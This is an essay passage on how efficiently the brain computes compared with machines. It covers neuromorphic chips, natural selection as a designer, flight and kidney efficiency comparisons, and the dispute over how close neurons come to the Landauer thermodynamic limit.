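Some engineers have tried to avoid the memory problem by building chips more like brains. These neuromorphic chips keep weights beside the circuits that use them, and in many designs the circuits communicate through spikes and do little between spikes. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine from 2024, combines 1,152 such chips and can simulate up to 1.15 billion simple neurons, a little over 1% of the number in a human brain.

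Peake lists neuromorphic chips among the designs in serious development but not among those that have reached real deployment, which include GPUs, Google's and Amazon's matrix-multiplying chips, and chips from Cerebras and Groq. This is weak evidence against computing with spikes, because researchers developed today's models and training methods on GPUs. A chip that runs them badly might suit methods that nobody has worked out yet.

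Keeping memory and computation together seems to help when speed for one user matters. Chips from Cerebras and Groq both hold model weights in on-chip memory, and neither uses spikes. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, and Stratechery gives its memory bandwidth as 21,000 terabytes a second, about 6,000 times that of an H100. SemiAnalysis reports that labs including OpenAI are evaluating these systems for work where people notice delays, such as live conversation.

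But memory of this kind takes up a lot of space. A Cerebras wafer is 21.5 centimetres on each side and holds 44 gigabytes, just over half as much as one H100. Storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take between 2,300 and 23,000 wafers.

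## Whether natural selection designs well or badly

The brain may be wasteful because its parts are slow, and also because it evolved. Yudkowsky argues that a process without foresight comes close to the best design only in special cases, and that general intelligence is not one of them. Biologists have evidence for and against this view of evolution, since some organs look botched and others work about as well as physics allows.

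### How selection searches

Mutations change an animal's DNA at random, meaning a mutation is no more likely to happen because it would help the animal. Most mutations that have any effect do harm. An animal with a helpful mutation leaves more offspring on average, so the mutation tends to spread, and later mutations build on it.

Every intermediate version of an evolved design has to survive and breed. Engineers can leave an engine in pieces until a better one is ready, but a line of animals needs a working heart in every generation. Selection therefore improves a design by small steps from its current state. It can get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse, even if a very different design would be much better.

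Luck also affects which mutations spread. In 1927 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that a new mutation that raises the expected number of offspring by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a large population. A mutation with an advantage of 1% therefore disappears 98 times out of 100, usually because its first few carriers happen not to pass it on. A mutation that does spread takes roughly (2/s) × ln(2N) generations in a population of N breeding adults. Geneticists often use N = 10,000 for our ancestors, so a mutation with a 1% advantage would have taken about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years. When s is below about 1/(2N), which is one in 20,000 for this population, chance affects whether the mutation spreads much more than its advantage does.

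That threshold is low enough for selection to act on small energy savings in the brain. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy, so a mutation that made it use 1% less would save 0.2% of the body's energy. Selection could favour the mutation if this saving raised the number of offspring by more than 0.005%. We should therefore expect little waste that one small change could remove, but waste can last for hundreds of millions of years if removing it takes many changes at once.

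### Tinkering

The biologist François Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer in his 1977 essay "Evolution and Tinkering". Unlike an engineer, who works from a plan with materials and tools chosen for the job, a tinkerer uses whatever is lying around. Natural selection did this when it turned part of a fish's gullet into a lung. Jacob thought the human brain evolved in a similar way, with a new cortex growing on top of older structures that it only partly controls. He likened the result to a jet engine on a horse cart. Neuroscientists have since abandoned part of this picture, because other vertebrates have counterparts of the cortex and the older structures kept changing alongside it.

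The usual example of tinkering is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the voice box. Its left branch runs down into the chest, loops around the main artery from the heart and climbs back up the neck. In a giraffe this detour is several metres long. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a direct path to the gills, behind a blood vessel. As necks grew longer and the heart moved down into the chest, the vessel pulled the nerve with it. Each small increase in length did almost no harm, while moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required a drastic change in the embryo.

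In *Kluge* (2008), the psychologist Gary Marcus extended the argument to the mind. Engineers call a clumsy fix that works a kluge. A computer stores each item at a known address, but people find memories through cues, so similar memories get mixed up. Someone who parks in the same garage every day may struggle to remember where the car is today. Marcus thinks a search engine has the better design because it searches by cues but keeps exact addresses underneath.

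These examples are good evidence that selection can leave a poor design in place. They are much weaker evidence about M, the least computing that could do the brain's work. The nerve wastes tissue and a little time, and human memory makes mistakes, but neither fact shows how many operations a better brain would save.

### Old abilities and new ones

Yudkowsky's character in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* expects the most waste in complicated abilities that evolved recently. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the last three million years, or about 120,000 generations. Language may be only a few hundred thousand years old, and written arithmetic is a few thousand years old. A mutation with a 1% advantage takes 2,000 generations to spread. Many mutations can spread at once, but selection has still had little time to refine the newest abilities.

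Moravec similarly observed in 1988 that it was easy to make computers do things people find hard, such as algebra, and hard to make them do things a toddler can, such as recognising objects and walking around them. He thought this was because selection had been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought was recent and people did it badly.

Chess programs are evidence for his view. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires against human masters, with nine wins and a draw, while running on a mobile phone. The phone's processor ran at 528 million cycles a second, so it did at most about a billion simple operations a second, a millionth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Even if only 1% of a player's brain works on the game, the phone used about 10,000 times less computing power than that 1%. For chess, then,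 M is far below F, the estimate of the brain's computing power.

But it isn't clear how much of general intelligence is new. The human cortex has largely the same layers and cell types as that of other mammals, but more neurons than most. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by Jacob Cannell, points out that large brains evolved separately in primates, whales and elephants, and that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, compared with our 20 billion. If intelligence comes mostly from having many copies of an old learning circuit, selection has had more than 100 million years to refine that circuit. The recent parts would be language and whatever else people have that other large-brained animals lack.

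### Parts that are hard to improve

Some biological parts leave almost no room for improvement. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne found that people in a dark room could see a very faint flash when their rods, the receptors used in dim light, absorbed between 5 and 14 photons. Because the light fell on about 500 rods, two photons seldom hit the same one, so a single photon must be enough to trigger a rod. Denis Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau confirmed this for toads in 1979 by recording the electric current from single rods. No detector can respond to less than one photon. Yet by Hecht's estimate about nine in ten of the photons that reached the eye never triggered a rod, while the best camera sensors register more than 90% of the light that falls on them.

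The layout of the vertebrate retina has long been a standard example of bad design. Light has to pass through layers of neurons before it reaches the receptors, and the optic nerve leaves the eye through a gap in the receptors, which creates a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot because its receptors are in front of the nerve fibres.

Defenders of our layout reply that because the receptors face backwards, they lie against a layer of cells that recycles their old membrane, next to a dense bed of blood vessels. This position suits the receptors, which use a lot of energy and replace about a tenth of their light-sensitive membrane every day. In 2007 Kristian Franze and colleagues shone light through individual Müller cells, which span the retina, and found that they carry light past the other layers much as optical fibres would. The layout therefore does less harm than it appears to, though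 it isn't the best possible, since the blind spot remains. Selection may have made many small improvements to an arrangement that it couldn't reverse.

Other researchers have measured how efficiently nervous systems use their wiring. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 11 main clusters of neurons, which could be arranged along its body in about 40 million orders. In the 1990s Christopher Cherniak had a computer try them all and found that the real order used the least wire. Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues calculated in 2002 that axons and dendrites should fill three-fifths of the cortex's grey matter if it kept signal delays and wire length to a minimum, and their measurements came close to that. In 2006 Chklovskii's group calculated the best positions for 279 of the worm's individual neurons, and most of the real neurons were near them, though some were far away.

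Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag reported a less favorable result the same year. They found that rearranging individual neurons could shorten the worm's wiring by 48%, and that rearranging areas of a macaque's cortex could shorten its wiring by 32%. They suggested that the extra wiring is worthwhile because long connections let signals pass through fewer intermediate neurons. The worm's wiring can be as short as possible if only whole clusters of neurons can move, yet nearly twice as long as necessary if each neuron can move separately.

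*Principles of Neural Design* (2015), by Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, explains much of the nervous system as a way to save space and energy. An axon that carries twice as much information per second must be thicker, and it takes up more than twice the space and uses more than twice the energy. Spreading information over many thin, slow axons therefore takes less space and energy than sending it down a few fast ones. On this account, slow parallel signalling is an efficient design as well as a way of coping with slow cells. But if selection minimized energy and space, it did not necessarily minimize the number of operations, because a method with more operations can still use less energy and space overall if each operation uses little enough.

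### From vision to the whole brain

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues from cases like these that the brain as a whole is close to the best possible for its size and energy supply. His evidence about circuits comes mainly from vision. The retina compresses an image by removing what neighbouring points have in common, and Cannell considers it close to the best filter for doing so. He also cites the edge detectors that artificial networks share with the primary visual cortex. The brain recognises an object in a hundred steps or fewer, which he regards as close to the minimum.

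He extends this conclusion to the rest of the cortex, arguing that it is a general learning system and that the visual areas specialise in vision only because they receive input from the eyes. Experiments on ferrets partly support him. Mriganka Sur's group rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The auditory cortex developed cells that detected edges, but its map of edge directions was less orderly than that of a normal visual cortex. This suggests that one area of the cortex can learn to do what another normally does, though perhaps not equally well.

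Cannell also regards the success of neural networks as evidence, arguing that evolution and engineering are very different kinds of search and that both arrived at similar circuits. But the two searches weren't independent, because engineers borrowed the idea of a neural network from the brain and then developed it on parallel chips. Their agreement is good evidence that both found a strong solution among shallow, parallel methods, but weaker evidence that no very different method would need less computing.

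The essay's footnotes exclude much of what Yudkowsky's character has in mind. One says the case for inefficiency is "quite strong" for tasks that recently became important, such as multiplying large numbers. Another excludes the learned methods people use to discover new physics or reason about investments. Cannell's view of the circuits is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's view of the reasoning that runs on them.

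Gradient descent, like natural selection, improves a system in small steps without foresight, so artificial networks give some idea of how much waste such a search can leave. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues trained two well-known image classifiers, removed the least important connections and retrained the rest. They eliminated about 90% of the connections without losing accuracy. If the brain contained a similar amount of waste, M would be at most a tenth of F. But the brain also removes many of its own synapses during childhood, so it may already have lost most of the connections it can easily do without.

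This comparison also weakens the premise that human designers have an advantage because they can plan ahead. Engineers plan a neural network's overall structure, but training sets its billions of weights through a search in small steps. This search has two advantages over natural selection. It calculates a useful direction of change for every weight at once, and a half-trained network doesn't have to work well, whereas organisms have to survive and reproduce at every stage of their evolution.

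### Birds, butterflies and aircraft

Comparing evolved devices with engineered ones might show how well natural selection designs things in general. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with a range of flying machines. It uses two measures, the distance travelled per unit of energy and that distance multiplied by the flier's mass. The table gives average estimates for some of these animals and machines.

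| Flier | Metres per kilojoule | Kilogram-metres per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350,000 | 0.21 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 2.2 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model plane that crossed the Atlantic) | 32 | 0.12 |
| Gossamer Albatross (human-powered aircraft) | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.13 | 0.042 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.61 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered drone) | 1,490 | 111.7 |

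In the original version of the study, which did not include the Zephyr, AI Impacts found that the albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the best machine on the measure that includes mass. By distance alone, the butterfly was at least 3,000 times as efficient as any machine. The blog post *flights of wonder* describes the result as mostly a win for evolution, and adds that a monarch can probably fly 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. AI Impacts added the Zephyr in 2022, which put engineers ahead by a factor of 50 on the measure that includes mass.

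That lead is doubtful. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides a flight of 56,000 kilometres by the energy in one full charge of the drone's batteries, about 37,600 kilojoules, but solar panels kept recharging the batteries during the 26-day flight. If the Zephyr used one charge every night, its score falls to at most 57 metres per kilojoule, or 4.3 kilogram-metres per joule, only about twice the albatross's. AI Impacts deliberately left out energy from sun and wind, which also raises the albatross's score, since the bird gains much of its energy by soaring.

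The measures give different results because they count different things. A 747 weighs hundreds of tonnes, so it does badly by distance alone and fairly well once its mass is counted. Speed can also favour either the aircraft or the animal, depending on how it is measured. According to ScienceBlog's *Birds, bats and insects hold secrets for aerospace engineers*, a Blackbird jet at nearly 2,000 miles per hour covers 32 of its own body lengths each second, while a pigeon at 50 miles per hour covers 75, though the jet is 40 times as fast in miles per hour. An airline would still choose the 747 despite the butterfly's remarkable efficiency.

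AI Impacts considers its results weak evidence about the best that evolution or engineering could achieve, because the sample is small and none of the fliers was optimized solely for efficiency by these measures.

### Kidneys, solar panels and AI models

Paul Christiano made a rougher comparison over a wider range of devices. A dialysis machine averages about 170 watts over the week, whereas he guesses that the kidneys it replaces use about half a watt. Solar panels convert light to energy slightly better than plants do, but they take about 10,000 times as long to repay the energy spent on making them. According to Ajeya Cotra's summary of his results in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), human devices typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, and take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture.

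Cotra estimated the computing needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She thought running a brain was somewhat like running a device, and training a brain was somewhat like manufacturing one. Partly for this reason, she assumed that a transformative model would need about 10^16 FLOP/s to run, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She also based this figure on comparisons between AI systems and animals that seem to have similar computing power, according to Astral Codex Ten's review, *Biological Anchors*. One comparison matched a program that plays the video game StarCraft with a honeybee, and the reviewer couldn't work out what the two were supposed to be equally impressive at.

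Christiano's comparison is better evidence about R, the computing that engineers need given what they know, than about M. A dialysis machine, for example, reflects the medical engineering of its time, and better ones may follow. The comparison also measures energy, and a device can waste energy without doing any unnecessary arithmetic. The one entry about computing compares a chip's FLOP per joule with the brain's, which requires an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, so it can't show whether the brain uses those operations well.

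Cotra thought it quite unlikely that a transformative model could run on only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s, because AI architectures would then have to be much more efficient than the brain's. A language model that applies 100 billion weights to each token and writes five tokens a second, faster than most people talk, uses about 10^12 FLOP/s. Models of roughly this size now write working software and answer difficult questions in many fields. They don't do everything a brain does, so their abilities don't prove that M is a thousand times smaller than F. But for the tasks they do well, a penalty based on the examples of kidneys and solar panels looks hard to defend.

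### Good designs for a different purpose

Selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and have children. *Shortcut Brains* (Do the Math, 2024) observes that brains must also have drawbacks, or every creature would have a large one. An adult's brain uses a fifth of the body's resting energy but makes up only about 2% of its weight. In a child of about five, the brain uses roughly two-thirds of the body's resting energy. A large data centre can draw 100 megawatts, enough for five million brains at 20 watts each.

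Natural selection produces different designs under different limits. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in 28 species of bird. Parrots and songbirds had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. Extra weight makes flying harder, so selection favored tightly packed neurons more strongly in birds. Human brains are evidently not as compact as brain tissue can be, though tighter packing wouldn't reduce the number of operations.

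A brain also has to build itself from a single cell, work while it grows, and last for decades without replacement parts. Some of its capacity may be a reserve against damage. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a young child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and some of these children grow up to study and hold jobs, despite a weak arm and the loss of half their field of view. If a machine could do without the second hemisphere, it would need about half the computing power, which is a small saving compared with the factor of 10,000 between the ends of Carlsmith's range.

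A machine would save little computation by leaving out the bodily functions handled by the brain stem and the other regions outside the cortex and cerebellum, because those regions contain only about 1% of the brain's neurons. A bigger saving would have to come from the cortex or the cerebellum, and nobody knows how much of their activity a machine for writing or science could omit.

Whether the brain is a good design therefore depends partly on which tasks it is judged by. Its estimated computing power is a poor guide to what a machine needs to play chess, as the program Pocket Fritz shows. But natural selection has worked longest on abilities such as climbing trees, finding food and raising children, so there is less reason to expect that a machine could do these with far less computing power than the brain.

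### Kokotajlo's argument from flight

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, accepts that the brain is complex and efficient but argues that AI need not be. He is responding to people who conclude that human-level AI is far off because the brain can do things AI can't, such as learn from little data. In his view, the brain would have these features whether or not intelligence required them. He writes that "my brain would still look the way it does" even if a simple network ten times its size were enough for transformative AI.

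Kokotajlo argues that selection favours built-in instincts and clever specialised circuits because they do the same job in less space and with less learning. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, would be hard to carry around and would not fit through the birth canal. An animal can't get ten times as much experience from a childhood ten times as long, because a predator would probably kill it first. Selection already tests millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it can find such circuits without extra trials. Kokotajlo also suggests that much of the brain's complexity may serve to make people want what helps them reproduce, a function that a machine doesn't need.

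Kokotajlo compares AI to the aeroplane. He imagines someone in the late 1800s predicting that flying machines would arrive soon after engines could match bird muscle in power for their weight. A sceptic replies that nobody knows how birds soar or steer. Kokotajlo had an assistant collect figures for engines of the period, which matched bird muscle at about the time of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903. He concludes that the decade of the aeroplane's invention depended on engine power, although insight determined who invented it. Cruder designs would have worked with more powerful engines, and he expects larger networks and longer training to make AI easier in the same way.

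Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky disagree about how well selection designs, but their claims about computing are compatible. Yudkowsky's character holds that M is below F. Kokotajlo says engineers could succeed with a cruder program that needs more computing power, so AI may be achievable even if R is above F. A sceptic who cites a feature of the brain against Kokotajlo has to show that AI needs that feature and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power.

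Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence and wants to see a study of other inventions with a model in nature. Nuclear fusion would be a discouraging example. It powers the sun, and since the 1950s physicists have known roughly how hot and dense the fuel must be and how long they must confine it, but fusion still doesn't supply commercial power. Flight may also be an easier problem than intelligence. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once. This could mean that intelligence is hard to produce, or only that the benefits of a very large brain seldom justify the extra food it requires.

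The blog post *brains planes blimps and algorithms* draws a different lesson from the Wright brothers. They studied birds at length, developed simple models of lift, tested them in a wind tunnel, and built a machine with wings. On this reading, nature's design was a useful guide to the principle of flight, even though the brothers left out the feathers and the flapping.

Helicopters are a harder case for Kokotajlo. To show how extra power makes flight easier, he described a craft with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity, but later admitted that the low centre of gravity would not have kept it stable. Real inventors also struggled with stability. In 1907 a machine built by Louis Breguet and Charles Richet lifted a man off the ground, but four other men had to hold it steady. Practical helicopters did not appear until the late 1930s. Engines strong enough to lift a person straight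 up existed about thirty years before anyone knew how to control the aircraft, whereas aeroplanes flew almost as soon as they had suitable engines.

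## How close the brain comes to physical limits on energy

Comparisons with aircraft and kidneys are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows how good the best possible aircraft or kidney would be. Computing has a firmer standard. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a device must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. Some researchers use this minimum, the Landauer limit, to put an upper bound on how much computing the brain could do on 20 watts. Others use it to judge how wasteful the brain is, and their estimates range from almost perfectly efficient to using more than a billion times as much energy as necessary.

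### Deriving the limit

A memory cell that holds one bit can be in either of two states. Erasing the bit means setting the cell to zero whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. For W equally likely states, entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit therefore lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2.

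The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy can't fall, so the cell's surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Adding entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes an amount of heat equal to T times the entropy added. Hence

heat given off per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

Jess Riedel, a physicist whom Carlsmith consulted, says in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) that the limit is almost a restatement of the definition of temperature, which is the energy needed to get rid of a given amount of entropy. The relevant temperature for the brain is that of the blood and skull, because its heat has to leave through them. At 310 kelvin the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. At 20 watts, the brain could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, if all its energy went into erasing them.

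### From erased bits to a ceiling on FLOP/s

Carlsmith uses this number as a rough ceiling on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. In an ordinary computer, an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least eight bits unless the machine saves an input. A computer running on 20 watts at body temperature could therefore do at most 9 × 10^20 such operations a second. Real multiplier circuits also discard intermediate results, and an efficient design erases about 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 a second.

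The brain doesn't do ordinary arithmetic, so Carlsmith also has to assume that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that a single FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation. Neither assumption follows from the laws of physics. Splitting a number into its two prime factors loses no information, since multiplying the factors recovers the number, but it can take an enormous amount of arithmetic. In theory, a machine can avoid nearly all erasures in any computation by using reversible steps, which preserve enough information to be undone.

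The physicists Carlsmith consulted disagree about how useful reversible computing is. Riedel says that making a large computation reversible would slow it down by only a factor of two or three. David Wolpert argues, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), that the energy savings disappear once the machine has to clear its memory for the next problem. Riedel's reply to this kind of objection is that the inputs and outputs usually take up far less memory than the intermediate results, so not erasing those results still saves most of the energy.

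Both men nevertheless accept the ceiling as a reasonable first estimate. Riedel expects the brain to erase a lot of information, because its work is mostly discarding detail. For example, trillions of photons reach the eye from an approaching rock, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right.

They also think the brain is far less energy-efficient than physics allows. Riedel points out that most of what happens in brain tissue, such as maintaining cells, gives off heat without computing anything. Wolpert notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. He helped calculate that the ribosome, which assembles proteins in cells, uses only about 100 times the Landauer minimum energy. He expects neurons to do much worse, though he says he doesn't know.

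Chemistry suggests a lower ceiling. ATP, the molecule that fuels cells, releases about 25 kT of energy, where kT is roughly the energy of random thermal motion in a molecule. At twenty watts, the brain can use at most 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very confident that the brain would need at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which gives a maximum of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

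Even that limit is 20,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, so it does little to narrow the middle of the range, but it is more useful for testing the highest estimates. Imitating every neuron with a seven-layer network would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If neurons did that much 8-bit arithmetic in the ordinary way, erasing eight bits per operation, the Landauer minimum alone would be nearly 50 watts, which is more than the brain uses. Either neurons do something that takes many FLOP to imitate but erases few bits, or most of the arithmetic in the imitation is unnecessary.

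### Yudkowsky's half a million

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the character Eliezer says the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the physical limit for its temperature. He gives no calculation for this figure, but attributes the inefficiency to the thousands of ions (charged atoms) that every stretch of axon and dendrite has to pump back across its membrane after each spike.

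Carlsmith's figures make the size of this gap plausible. A spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 kT and reaches 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which works out to between a million and a hundred million kT per synapse. Erasing one bit takes 0.69 kT. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) also places the brain about a factor of a million from the limit, but describes the comparison as loose because a FLOP involves many bits.

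Eliezer contrasts neurons with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP. It sits in a membrane inside the mitochondria, the cell's power-generating compartments. Other proteins pump protons to one side of the membrane, and as the protons flow back through the enzyme, they turn a rotor that drives ATP production. The enzyme can also run backwards, using ATP to pump protons. Only a machine that loses little energy as heat can be reversed so easily.

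The comparison mixes two kinds of efficiency. ATP synthase converts energy from one form to another, so its maximum efficiency is 100%. Estimates of the brain's efficiency depend on assumptions about how many operations it performs and the minimum energy each could take. Jacob Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about that minimum.

### Cannell's calculation

*Brain Efficiency* argues that no practical machine could run at the Landauer limit, because thermal noise would overwhelm a signal with so little energy. The limit is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is the energy an electron gains when it moves through one volt. At the limit, a switch is wrong 49% of the time. At 0.1 eV it is wrong about 1% of the time, and at 1 eV it is almost never wrong.

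Cannell then calculates the least energy a synapse could use. He assumes that the more precise synapses multiply a signal by a weight to about 8 bits of precision, enough to distinguish 256 levels. A synapse represents these levels by the number of charged particles that cross the membrane, and random errors in this count grow as its square root. Keeping the error to one part in 256 therefore requires 256 squared, or about 65,000, particles, which he rounds to 100,000. At 0.1 eV per particle, one operation takes 6,000 to 10,000 eV, or roughly 10^-15 joules. With 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second, the brain's synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

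For the wiring, he treats an axon or a metal wire as a chain of elements about a nanometre long, each of which must use the energy of a reliable bit to pass a signal on. Moving a bit one millimetre therefore takes about 10^-13 joules. His figures imply about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites carrying 10 bits a second, which would take another watt. He puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, so he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

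If Cannell is right, engineers have little room to make hardware more efficient than a brain. He therefore expects AI to improve more gradually after it matches people. If the brain is instead a million times less efficient than the practical limit, machines could keep improving at past rates for perhaps two decades.

The result is sensitive to the assumed precision, because each extra bit quadruples the number of particles needed. At 4.7 bits, the precision Carlsmith cites for a synapse, about 700 particles would be enough, and the minimum energy would fall a hundredfold. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but says the precise ones account for most of the energy. He also says that artificial networks need about 8 bits per weight while learning.

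In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Yudkowsky objected that transmitting a spike across a synapse takes about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries the signal. The cell must then recover those molecules and pump back thousands of ions. He couldn't see how so many irreversible steps could be within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell answered that the large numbers provide precision, and that a synapse also stores a weight and updates it. By the square-root rule, 10,000 molecules give a precision of one part in 100. But this justifies using so many molecules only if counting particles is the best way to multiply.

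### The disputed premise

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 post by DaemonicSigil, argues that a digital circuit could store the two 8-bit numbers as 16 separate bits. Erasing all 16 at the Landauer limit takes less than 0.32 eV, almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Making the bits reliable need not dissipate more energy, because a machine can give each bit plenty of energy and recover most of it afterwards.

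The table shows what each set of assumptions implies for a brain that does 10^15 multiplications a second on 20 watts. The middle rows use Carlsmith's figures for digital multipliers, which have about 3,000 transistors or erase about 512 bits.

| How the machine multiplies two 8-bit numbers | Least energy per multiplication | Brain's power compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Counts 65,000 particles and loses 0.1 eV on each | 6,000 eV | 20 times |
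| Switches 3,000 transistors and loses 1 eV on each | 3,000 eV | 40 times |
| Erases 512 bits and loses 1 eV on each | 500 eV | 250 times |
| Erases 512 bits at the Landauer limit | 10 eV | 13,000 times |
| Erases only the 16 input bits, at the Landauer limit | 0.3 eV | 400,000 times |

The last row comes close to Yudkowsky's half a million, and adding a watt for wiring to the first row gives Cannell's factor of ten. Switching from analogue to digital explains little of the difference, most of which depends on whether the machine must lose the energy in its signals each time it uses them. Cannell assumes that it must, as today's chips and neurons do, while DaemonicSigil assumes only that the machine obeys the laws of thermodynamics.

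Cannell replied that he had meant "conventional" computers, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He argued that machines that recover their signal energy may never be practical at room temperature, and that hardly anyone is trying to build them. His figure of 1 eV, or about 37 kT, is reasonable for conventional machines, since *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* puts ambitious but realistic future circuits at tens of kT per bit. By that standard the brain is perhaps 20 to 250 times above the minimum, or ten times that if it does only 10^14 operations a second. Yudkowsky's figure is about right as a thermodynamic limit, but it is a poor guide to what engineers can soon build.

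### Wires, and how the prize was judged

Cannell's treatment of wires drew stronger objections. DaemonicSigil pointed out that moving a bit doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, objected to the idea that a wire copies a bit from one nanometre to the next. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises smoothly over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the rest of the wire rises at almost the same time, so no part of the wire holds an old bit that has to be erased.

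A commenter called spxtr checked the claim against a real product, a 100-metre coaxial cable. With one watt of signal at 5 gigahertz, the cable loses over 90% of the power as heat, but information theory implies it could still carry about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the heat by the bits and the distance gives about 5 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre, well below Cannell's lowest bound of 10^-14. A thick cable can't replace the tiny wires on a chip, but a fundamental limit has to hold for both. Wires on chips do use about as much energy as Cannell says, but for engineering reasons.

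These exchanges were part of a contest. The organiser offered $250 to anyone who checked Cannell's technical claims in depth, and others, including Cannell, added money. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* lists the winners as Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who received $150 each. The organiser, a self-described layman in these subjects, rewarded new and substantial technical arguments and had said in advance that winning would not mean being right. Arguments about whether AI would make sudden progress didn't count.

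The organiser, a layman, had once given a talk on Cannell's views but later became much more sceptical of them. The organiser called the model of wires as chains of tiny elements probably invalid, but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. This change of mind is weak evidence. The cable calculation is stronger evidence because anyone can check it.

None of this directly concerns M, the least computing that could do the brain's work. A brain could erase every bit at the Landauer limit and still use a method that takes a thousand times more operations than necessary. Yudkowsky's character uses the waste in neurons only as a hint that the brain's much newer software is wasteful too. Cannell's calculation weakens that hint, because much of the apparent waste may be unavoidable when computing with cells, but it doesn't show that the brain's methods are efficient.

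### Where the cortex spends its energy

All these figures depend on what one counts as an operation, and some choices make the brain look almost as energy-efficient as physics allows. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* reports that the brain uses only 1.26 times its Landauer limit. The calculation appears in a preprint, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which assumes that the brain performs up to 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second and erases 128 bits in each. That would take at least 2.37 watts, which the preprint compares with 3 watts for computing and communication. With Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second instead, the same calculation puts the brain about 8,000 times above the limit.

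*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) puts the cortex exactly at the limit by counting the movements of single protons inside ion channels as logical operations. Nobody has shown that the brain computes with these movements. In *Upper Limit on the Thermodynamic Information Content of an Action Potential* (2020), Sterling Street calculated that the energy of one spike would be enough to erase about 3.4 × 10^11 bits. Street suggests that a spike might therefore carry much more than one bit, but the figure could equally reflect wasted energy.

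In *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) tried to separate the energy a neuron spends on computing from the energy it spends on moving signals. They consider a neuron that must raise its voltage from −66 to −50 millivolts before it fires. Charging the membrane that far takes about 2.7 × 10^-13 joules. If each spike carries 6 bits, the neuron uses over 15 million times the Landauer minimum per bit, and allowing for inhibition and leakage raises this figure about 100-fold.

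They attribute 99.998% of the energy to communication within the cell, mainly carrying charge from the synapses to the place where the spike starts. The rest goes to the final step, in which a few molecular gates respond to the last arriving signals and trigger the spike. They predict that this step runs close to the limit. Their definition preserves the idea that neurons compute efficiently only by counting nearly all the energy as communication, but a neuron can't compute without bringing its inputs together.

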